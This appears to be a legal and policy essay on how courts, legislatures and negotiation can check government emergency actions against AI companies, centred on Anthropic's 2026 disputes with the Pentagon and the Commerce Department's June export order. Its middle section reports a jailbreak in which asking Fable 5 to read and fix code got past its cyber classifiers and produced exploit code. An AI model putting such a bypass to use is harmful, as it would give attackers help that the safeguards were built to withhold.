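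### Sunsets on AI decisions and standby powers for states

A legislature could also let a power continue while ending an AI system's permission to exercise it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems now act as centres of power in their own right, and that governments should subject them to checks and balances as they do other powerful institutions. A sunset on decision-making authority would fit that approach. For the first 30 days, an agency might let a system freeze bank accounts without an official's approval. After that, an official would have to sign every freeze unless the legislature renewed the permission.

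A time limit would work well against a system that makes a few hundred decisions a week and badly against one that can freeze 50,000 accounts in a night. A limit on the number of decisions would suit the second system better. If the permission expired after 500 freezes, it would run out within minutes on a busy night but last for weeks in a quiet period. The agency would need more staff in a real emergency, and if it could not find them, the limit would delay justified freezes too.

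State legislatures may already have standby powers. Thirty-five state constitutions contain a "continuity of government" provision based on a template the federal government promoted at the height of the Cold War. These provisions let legislatures take special steps to keep government running after a disaster. Legislatures have rarely invoked them, so courts have not settled which events trigger them or how far the powers go. Many of the provisions refer to an enemy attack, and it is unclear whether that would cover an AI system disabling a state's payment network, particularly if nobody knew who had launched it.

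States could amend the provisions now to say whether an AI incident counts and how long the powers last. The most valuable change for checking a governor would probably be to let the legislature call itself into session and vote remotely. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, so if a governor commandeered a data centre in August, members might need days to assemble. In Germany, if the national parliament cannot convene during an armed attack, a joint committee of members from both chambers can act in its place. A state could similarly let a small joint committee that includes opposition members suspend a governor's AI order within hours, until the full legislature meets.

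## How quickly can courts stop a government action?

In the recent US cases described below, challengers waited between a few hours and about a month for a first ruling. A single federal judge can stop an emergency action, even on a Saturday evening, while a legislature usually needs to be in session and have a majority. But a judge can act only after someone sues, and that person has to know about the action and show that it harms them.

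### From filing to final judgment

In the earlier example, an agency has told a cloud company to wipe a customer's servers by Friday night. The customer files a complaint in a federal district court, explaining what the agency did and which laws it broke. Filing the complaint doesn't block the agency's order, and the government normally has 60 days to answer, so the customer also asks for a temporary restraining order and attaches sworn statements about the harm.

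Federal rules let a judge grant a temporary restraining order without hearing from the government if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the government could respond. Most judges try to get a government lawyer on the phone anyway. The order can last up to 14 days, and the judge can usually extend it once for the same period. No general rule sets a deadline for the judge's decision.

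The next stage is the preliminary injunction. Since a 2008 Supreme Court case about navy sonar, a challenger has had to show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Both sides file evidence and argue at a hearing, so this stage usually takes weeks.

In court, irreparable harm means only harm that a later judgment could not remedy. Lost income usually doesn't count, because the losing side can pay it back. But the federal government is immune from many claims for damages. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), from the federal appeals court in Washington, treats a company's financial losses as irreparable when the company could not recover them even if it won.

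Whoever loses can appeal at once and ask for a stay. The appeals court considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it faces irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure the other side, and where the public interest lies. Appeals judges can also grant an administrative stay without having to decide who is probably right. This suspends the lower court's order for a few days while they read the papers.

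The last stage is the final judgment. A judge can skip the trial and grant summary judgment if the parties do not genuinely dispute any fact that matters. To make an injunction permanent, the winner must still show that the injury is irreparable, that money would not adequately compensate for it, that the balance of hardship favours an injunction, and that the injunction would not harm the public interest.

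### Anthropic v. Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic's lawsuits over its February dispute with the Pentagon went through nearly all these stages in two courts at once. The company would not let the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems.

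At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's 5:00 p.m. deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Eight agencies besides the Pentagon ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most of them within hours, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

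Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue twice. On 9 March, it challenged one designation and the president's directive before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, and the other designation directly in the D.C. Circuit.

Lin held a conference with the lawyers the next afternoon. Anthropic had asked for both a restraining order and an injunction, but she went straight to the injunction. She heard argument on 24 March, according to the forum post *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Preliminary Injunction Motion Hearing* (2026), and ruled for the company two days later.

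The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from carrying out the president's directive and barred the Pentagon from enforcing its designation and its ban on contractors. But Judge Lin suspended the injunction for seven days so the government could seek an emergency stay. The government appealed on 2 April, the last of the seven days, but never asked for an emergency stay.

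The injunction therefore took effect 34 days after the president's announcement. Anthropic took ten days to prepare its case, Lin took 17 to rule, and her suspension of the injunction added seven. If harm became permanent with τ = 30 days in the earlier formula, an injunction on day 34 could still have prevented about 32% of it. If Anthropic had sued on the first day and Lin had not suspended the injunction, it would have taken effect on day 17 and could have prevented about 57%. With τ = 3 days, either date would have been far too late.

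Some of the harm happened before the injunction. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the dispute. The injunction could not bring back customers who had already switched, and Lin left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers by lawful means.

The case in Washington went more slowly. Anthropic filed its emergency motion late on 11 March, and the court denied it 28 days later, on 8 April. The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm but called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They weighed it against the burden of making the military keep using an unwanted supplier during an active conflict, and did not address who was likely to win.

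They did agree to speed up the rest of the case. Anthropic filed its main brief two weeks later, and the court heard argument on 19 May. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, 129 days after the argument and 200 days after Anthropic sued.

By then Lin had ruled, in her final judgment on 27 August, that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The D.C. Circuit's majority rejected both kinds of claim. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were fair enough. The dissenting judge thought Congress had written the statute for threats such as foreign sabotage.

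The two courts applied different statutes, so both could be right about the designations, but their views of why the government acted are hard to reconcile. After six months of argument, careful judges still disagreed about whether this was an abuse, and a judge with six hours would presumably find it harder to tell.

The litigation is not over. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. The government's appeal against the March injunction is on hold in California, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) described a government appeal against the August judgment as likely too.

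The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only once. An official with two legal bases for the same measure can lose on one and keep much of the effect, so a challenger must win relief against both before the harm becomes permanent.

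### When officials do not obey

The government complied with Lin's injunction for more than five months, so delay was the main weakness in that case. In March 2025 a judge ruled within hours, but the ruling did not help the people on the planes.

On 15 March, a Saturday, the White House published a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets a president detain and deport citizens of an enemy nation during a war or invasion. It targeted Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. Lawyers for five detainees had sued before it was published, and that morning Judge James Boasberg, in Washington, temporarily barred the government from removing those five.

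Boasberg opened a hearing at 5 p.m. on whether to protect everyone else the proclamation covered. When government lawyers could not tell him whether flights were under way, he adjourned for about 40 minutes so they could find out. Two planes took off for Central America during the break. At about 6:45 p.m., with both planes in the air, he told the lawyers to have anyone covered by his order brought back. He issued a written order about 40 minutes later. The planes continued, and officials handed more than 130 men removed under the Act to a prison in El Salvador.

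The government argued that only the written order counted, that the written order did not mention turning planes around, and that the men had already left US territory. Boasberg rejected these arguments and found probable cause for criminal contempt in April. An appeals panel threw out his finding in August, and the contempt dispute was still going on at the end of the year.

Boasberg ruled before the effects became irreversible, while the pilots could still have turned back. A faster court might have helped a little, because an order at 5:15 p.m. would have reached the government before take-off. But if officials were prepared to ignore a judge, they could have ignored an earlier order too. Defiance calls for other remedies, such as contempt penalties or pilots who refuse to fly.

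The Supreme Court vacated Boasberg's orders on 7 April because the detainees should have sued where the government was holding them. It also held that the government must notify people early enough for them to go to court before it removes them under the Act.

That notice probably allowed the courts to stop removals in time later in the month. On 17 and 18 April officials at a detention centre in Texas handed out notices of removal about 24 hours before the planned removals. Lawyers filed an emergency motion at 12:34 a.m. on 18 April. The local judge had not ruled by 3:02 p.m., so they appealed, and by that evening they had taken the case to the Supreme Court. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 19 April the justices ordered the government not to remove anyone in the group until the Court said otherwise.

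This time officials obeyed, and the men stayed in Texas. The Supreme Court issued its binding order about a day after the first emergency motion. In May the justices treated the local judge's silence for 14 hours and 28 minutes as a refusal, so the detainees could appeal without waiting for him to rule.

An AI company might not get even a day's notice of an emergency action. If the government had to warn a company 24 hours before copying its model weights, a judge could hear the case first, but a dishonest company could use that time to hide a copy.

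### USAID

Courts had more time in the case of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, but they still could not restore it.

President Trump froze foreign aid on 20 January 2025. Organisations that depended on the money sued on 10 February, and Judge Amir Ali issued a restraining order against the freeze three days later. Normal payments did not resume. On 25 February Ali ordered the government to pay for finished work by the end of the next day. Chief Justice John Roberts paused that deadline hours before it expired. On 5 March the full Supreme Court declined, by five votes to four, to block Ali's order.

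During this dispute the administration said it was ending more than 90% of the agency's aid contracts, now giving as its reason that officials had reviewed each one. Ali's preliminary injunction on 10 March required the government to pay for work that organisations had done before his February order, but did not require it to revive the cancelled contracts.

USAID employees brought a separate case on 13 February against Elon Musk and his cost-cutting team. On 18 March Judge Theodore Chuang found that dismantling the agency was probably unconstitutional. He barred the team from making further cuts and restored staff access to email and other systems, but by then the headquarters had closed and most programmes had ended. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. USAID stopped running aid programmes on 1 July.

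Both problems occurred here. The delay was the 33 days Chuang took to rule. The government also didn't resume payments after Ali's first order, which looks more like disobedience, although it claimed to be complying. It then found a new legal reason for the same result, and it could do that again after losing a case over an AI order.

A court could make the government pay an old bill. It could not easily reopen a clinic that had dismissed its nurses.

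### How long do challengers wait?

The federal judiciary's regular statistics show how long civil cases take to finish but not how long a challenger waits for a first interim ruling, which matters much more here. A researcher could calculate these waits from trackers on the websites Just Security and Lawfare, which list hundreds of suits against the second Trump administration and their main rulings.

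The table uses seven prominent requests instead. One is the steel companies' challenge to President Truman's seizure of their mills on 8 April 1952. A judge refused the companies a restraining order on 9 April, and another granted an injunction on 29 April. An appeals court suspended the injunction on 30 April, and the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June.

| Case | Request filed | Ruling on interim relief | Wait |
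|---|---|---|---|
| Alien Enemies Act, Washington | 15 March 2025 | 15 March, granted | Hours |
| Alien Enemies Act, Texas | 18 April 2025 | 19 April, granted by the Supreme Court | About 1 day |
| Foreign aid freeze | 10 February 2025 | 13 February, granted | About 3 days |
| Anthropic, California | 9 March 2026 | 26 March, granted | 17 days |
| Steel seizure | 9 April 1952 | 29 April, granted | 20 days |
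| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | 11 March 2026 | 8 April, refused | 28 days |
| USAID employees | 13 February 2025 | 18 March, granted | 33 days |

Four of the seven rulings took more than two weeks. The fastest came when people were about to board planes and a judge could see that the next morning would be too late. Deleting an AI model might seem equally urgent to a judge who understood it. A takeover of computing power would probably be more like the Anthropic or steel cases.

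These are famous cases with experienced lawyers, so an ordinary company would probably take longer to prepare and file. The table also leaves out the time before each filing. The foreign aid organisations sued three weeks after the freeze began and got a ruling three days later.

### What slows or weakens relief

Challengers often have to argue before they know why the government acted. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it received Hegseth's formal determination, dated 3 March, 16 days later on 19 March. It had filed its emergency motion eight days before receiving it. The government also filed its opposition on 19 March, and Anthropic filed its reply four days later, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

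Classified evidence makes this harder. A judge can read it privately, but the challenger may never see it and so can't point out mistakes. The government can also claim that facts are state secrets and withhold them even from the judge, as it did when Boasberg asked for details of the March flights. In an AI case, the secret might be a test result suggesting that a model can help build a weapon. The government would have a good reason not to publish that, but the developer might be the only party able to spot a flaw in the test.

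Judges also defer to the executive on national security, especially early in a case, when they know least. In April the D.C. Circuit said it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgement. It also said it was an open question whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

By August the government had conceded that Anthropic had no such access once a model was in a national security system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the official record as slim. The whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after officials had taken two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The concession and the slim record are a strong argument against accepting a claim of danger without looking at the evidence. But the concession did not change the result in the D.C. Circuit, which, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer,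 found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

Deference does protect some justified actions. If a judge blocks a shutdown and the model then does serious damage, the company probably won't pay for it. Federal rules let a judge require whoever obtains an injunction to post a bond, which compensates the other party if it was wrongly restrained. Lin set Anthropic's bond at $100. A bond large enough to cover an AI disaster would keep almost every challenger out of court.

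Lin did have some evidence that her injunction was harmless. In August the government asked her to suspend the final injunction for seven days, and she refused because the government had identified no harm from five months under the preliminary one. But the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under the other designation during those months, so they are weak evidence of what a complete block would have done.

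A case can also become moot, meaning that a court can no longer give the challenger anything useful. If the government takes over a data centre for ten days, a judge who hears the case on day 20 has no occupation left to end. Courts make an exception for acts that are too short to litigate and likely to happen again to the same party.

The government also can't normally avoid a ruling just by stopping the action. It has to make it absolutely clear that it won't start again, and Lin found that it had not done so, partly because it still defended what it had done. Both exceptions only help prevent the government from repeating an action.

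In *Trump v. CASA*, on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court limited how many people one ruling can protect. Several judges had issued nationwide blocks on an order about birthright citizenship. The Court held, 6–3, that such universal injunctions probably exceed the courts' power, and that a judge should do no more than is needed to give complete relief to the people who sued.

Limiting an injunction to the party who sued would matter little if the government shut down a single model, because an injunction for the developer would restore the model for all its users. The limit would matter more if the government used AI for enforcement. If an AI system froze 50,000 accounts overnight and one owner won an injunction, the other 49,999 accounts might stay frozen.

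The owners could sue together as a class, and judges can protect a class provisionally while they decide whether it qualifies. The Supreme Court did this for the detainees in Texas. On 10 July, 13 days after the Court's decision in *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire approved a provisional class of affected children and blocked the citizenship order for them. *CASA* also left open whether judges can still set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. In March, Lin used that act to suspend the Pentagon's designation. The act is much less useful against export-control orders, because Congress has exempted most of them from this kind of review.

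Finally, challengers can lose time by waiting to sue. On 29 July 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI asked a federal judge to block a Minnesota law against apps that create fake nude images. The law was due to take effect on 1 August, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each use. Judge Donovan Frank refused a restraining order on 31 July. Techdirt's *Preliminary injunction stories* quotes his reasoning that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He set a preliminary injunction hearing for 19 August, so xAI faced at least 18 days under the law before it could get any relief.

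Techdirt found the reasoning a bit odd because the possible penalties were so large. The objection is fair, since a company can be slow to sue and still face real harm. But the ruling gives an AI company a reason to sue immediately after an emergency order, even while it is negotiating. Many companies would rather talk first, especially if the government is also a customer. Officials could exploit this by keeping the talks friendly until their engineers had finished the work.

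## What happened when the US government forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company took both models offline for all users within five hours. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court or legislature had ruled on it. Nobody deleted or copied the models, so even a late ruling could have restored some of the lost access. The case is therefore an easier test for existing checks than a deletion would be.

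### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack.

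On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next few hours differ. According to Digital Today, Politico reported that the administration asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily within 24 hours and that the company refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, and would not explain the "national security threat". Both accounts could be true, since an official also described hours of talks early that day.

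The models stayed online after the 90 minutes passed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. Fable 5's users had lost access. A judge would have had less than five hours on a Friday evening to rule before the shutdown.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, among them some of Anthropic's own staff. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

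The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Asking for nationality at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many businesses build models into their own tools, so a request may come from a company's software with no sign of who typed it. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

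### How an "is-informed" letter works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department normally publishes rules listing the civilian technologies and destinations that require an export licence. It can instead send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once. The company can apply for a licence but must stop the transaction while it waits.

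Officials can send such a letter without inviting public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that officials also do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the June order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

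Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country.

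It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a user in Toronto queries a model, the model weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

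Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests the government could reply that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build software for a cyberattack. The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign laboratories can learn enough this way, giving them access might amount to handing over the technology.

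Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts the distillation argument. The department's rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

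Rozenshtein called the order's legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The two analyses written with access to the letter's text are more sceptical. The order's weakest point is probably its claim over foreigners using the model remotely, and that claim caused the worldwide shutdown.

### Was the danger real?

The government never published its evidence. The Commerce Department did not release the letter, and Lutnick gave no reasons in it. Perez (2026) noted in *The Law of Stop* in October that officials had disclosed no specific national-security finding. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, as the office that assesses models.

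David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest statement of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic put its product ahead of safety by refusing to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Another official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

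Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaw was narrow. The company wrote that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous help.

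Anthropic later said it had deliberately set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests, as a margin for error. In its view, Amazon's technique was a narrow bypass that got the model to answer some requests inside that margin but none of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic also ran the same tasks on other models and found that eight of them, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code that Fable 5 had written to exploit a flaw. If so, taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop an attacker, who could have used any of those eight.

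Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. Its 12 June statement also didn't mention the exploit code, which the company acknowledged only on 30 June. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings. More than 80 security executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

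On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about what Amazon found. Officials may still have feared that somebody would turn a small bypass into a larger one, and Anthropic's comparison with other models does not rule that out. A weak case for this order also does not mean that the government should lack the power to issue one. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concludes that there was no jailbreak, but still thinks that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down and that the White House needs to be able to demand a shutdown when it has a good reason.

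### What could a court have reviewed?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can normally ask a judge to set aside a federal agency's decision if the agency gave no adequate reasons for it. Lutnick gave none in his letter, so this would probably have been Anthropic's best argument.

That route was unavailable because Congress had exempted export controls, with limited exceptions, in section 4821 of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act.

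A challenger can still argue that the department acted ultra vires, meaning that it exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The main precedent is a case brought by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company the department had put on its export blacklist over alleged forced labour. Judge Katsas (2022), writing for the D.C. Circuit, says the company claimed that the department had broken "clear and mandatory" legal limits. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the trial judge refused a preliminary injunction and the appeals court upheld the refusal.

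Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge that the law clearly puts remote access to a model outside export controls. Showing that the department chose the worse of two reasonable readings isn't enough in such a case. The department's earlier opinions would have helped Anthropic, but the distillation argument might have made the question look close, and the government would probably win a close case.

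Constitutional claims also remain available, since courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to bar them. Anthropic could have argued that the government denied it due process by giving it no reasons and no fair chance to respond. It could also have claimed retaliation, as it did successfully in California over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. To support that claim, it could have cited reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth's public celebration of the June order. But this time the government had a specific report of a security flaw, which would have made a retaliatory motive harder to prove.

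### The lawsuit

Anthropic apparently never sued over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with developers in Canada, filed a complaint in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the letter. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government might have answered that Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, had cut Legion off. Legion addressed this in its complaint, stating that Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

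Legion dropped the case once access returned, its law firm says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court decided whether access to a model is an export.

### Could any check have worked by day 18?

The controls ended on day 18, counting 12 June as day 0. The table estimates how much each check could have shortened that period if it had gone against the government. The rows for the vote and the sunset assume that Congress had already passed such a rule, which it had not. The rows for a preliminary injunction and a final judgment use the timing of Anthropic's spring case in California, where Judge Lin took 17 days from filing to grant an injunction and 171 days to issue a final judgment.

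| Check | Earliest effect | Days of restriction avoided, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining order, if Anthropic sued that weekend | About day 3 (15 June) | 15 |
| Order lapses unless Congress approves it within 7 days | Day 7 (19 June) | 11 |
| Preliminary injunction, if Anthropic sued on day 0 | Day 17 (29 June) | 1 |
| Preliminary injunction in Legion's case | Day 28 (10 July) | 0 |
| 30-day sunset | Day 30 (12 July) | 0 |
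| Final judgment, if Anthropic sued on day 0 | Day 171 (30 November) | 0 |

A preliminary injunction would have shortened the shutdown by only one day, even if Anthropic had sued within hours of receiving the letter. If the judge had then suspended the injunction for a week, as Lin did in March, it would not have shortened the shutdown at all.

A restraining order is the only existing check that could have prevented most of the lost access. Judges had granted such orders within three days in the foreign aid and Alien Enemies Act cases. But to grant one here, a judge would have had to decide over a weekend that an untested claim was likely to succeed under a narrow form of review. The judge would have seen a letter with no reasons, and Anthropic did not yet have a fix for the bypass. If the government was right about the danger, the order would have put a vulnerable model back online for about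 two weeks.

She might have reduced that risk by splitting the order. For example, she could have let Anthropic serve customers who declared themselves citizens or permanent residents, and barred the government from penalising the company for honest mistakes. Foreign users would have had to wait for a hearing. A spy could have lied on the form, but many of the Americans the order did not cover would have got the model back.

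The seven-day vote would probably have worked less well in practice than it appears to in the table. Bloomberg published the letter on day 4, so members of Congress would have had three days to study it, with no official explanation of the threat. The president's party controlled both chambers, which made a yes vote likely. A yes vote would have kept the order in force and made it harder to challenge in court. If Congress had failed to vote, both models could have returned on 19 June, whether or not Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

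A 30-day sunset would have expired 12 days after the government voluntarily lifted the controls. It might have affected the talks slightly, because Anthropic would have known it could wait. But Lutnick could have sent a new letter on day 30 unless the law forbade it.

Congress asked questions at the July hearing, about two weeks after both models came back online. Democrats objected to making policy by private letter, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

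### How the models came back

The government and Anthropic ended the shutdown by negotiating. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and daily talks followed. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder of the company, met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

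On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies without a licence, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline.

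Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which of these changes had persuaded him. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day.

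The talks led Anthropic's engineers to fix the bypass before the public got the model back, which no judge could have ordered quickly. The Commerce Department's spokesman described the two weeks before the partial release as fast. If the danger was real, that is a fair defence of the process.

But negotiation worked because both sides wanted a quick end. Rozenshtein observes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government its own reason to settle. An administration that wanted to damage a company would not have that reason, and the letter set no date for the ban to end.

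A ruling against the government would also have limited what it could do next. Because the parties settled, the department can still send the same kind of letter and rely on the same disputed reading of "export". Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the voluntary testing system that President Trump set up in June. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this limited release without issuing an export order.

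### What users did and did not get back

On 1 July people around the world could use Fable 5 again through Anthropic's own website and tools, with access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow as soon as possible. On 30 June, after the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about which other American and foreign partners would receive Mythos 5, so its agreement with officials still affected who got the model.

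Fable 5 also came back with tighter restrictions. The new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it would reduce these errors over time.

Subscribers lost most of an introductory offer too. The offer included Fable 5 in Anthropic's paid plans from 9 to 22 June, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), but the shutdown came on the fourth day. Anthropic then made a new offer that let subscribers use up to half of their weekly usage allowance on the model through 7 July. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products went more than two weeks without it, and those that had switched to another model had to decide whether to risk switching back.

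## Can a check that comes late still restrain, and does AI enforcement change that?

A court that rules months after an emergency order can still affect what happens on the first day, because the people involved expect the ruling. Suppose an agency tells a cloud company on Monday to hand over all of a customer's files. The company's lawyer expects the customer to sue, so she asks for a written order that names a statute. The agency's lawyer, who would have to defend the order in court, narrows it to one account. The company's engineer copies nothing until both lawyers finish on Thursday, and no judge has seen the order by then.

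The pause also makes an actual ruling more useful. With τ = 3 days in the earlier formula, a judge who rules on Friday could prevent about 26% of the harm if the engineer started on Monday and about 72% if he started on Thursday.

This restraint works only if people expect a court to rule against the order, would lose something if it did, and can refuse or delay. Each of these conditions can fail.

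### Who expects to pay?

When the US government loses a claim for money, the Treasury normally pays, not the official who gave the order, and he may have left office by then. Suppose he sees a 60% chance that somebody will sue, a 50% chance that the challenger will win, and a 20% chance that the ruling will come while he still has the job. The chance that he will still be in office when the government loses is then 6%.

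Later review probably restrains career staff more than the political appointees who instruct them. An agency's lawyer, for example, may hope to work at the agency for another 20 years, and she could lose her licence for misleading a judge.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and went to court. After the company won its first injunction, Danny Werfel, a former head of the US tax agency, wrote *Pentagon Anthropic Deadlock Demands Thorough Checks on AI Use*. He said a court appeared to have upheld the common assumption that contractors can limit how the government uses their technology and can generally decline the work without consequence. That reading now looks too optimistic, since the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion six months later.

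OpenAI, by contrast, went along with the government's request for a limited launch of GPT-5.6, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. A company may comply because it expects a lawsuit to take months, in which case the slowness of the courts helps the government.

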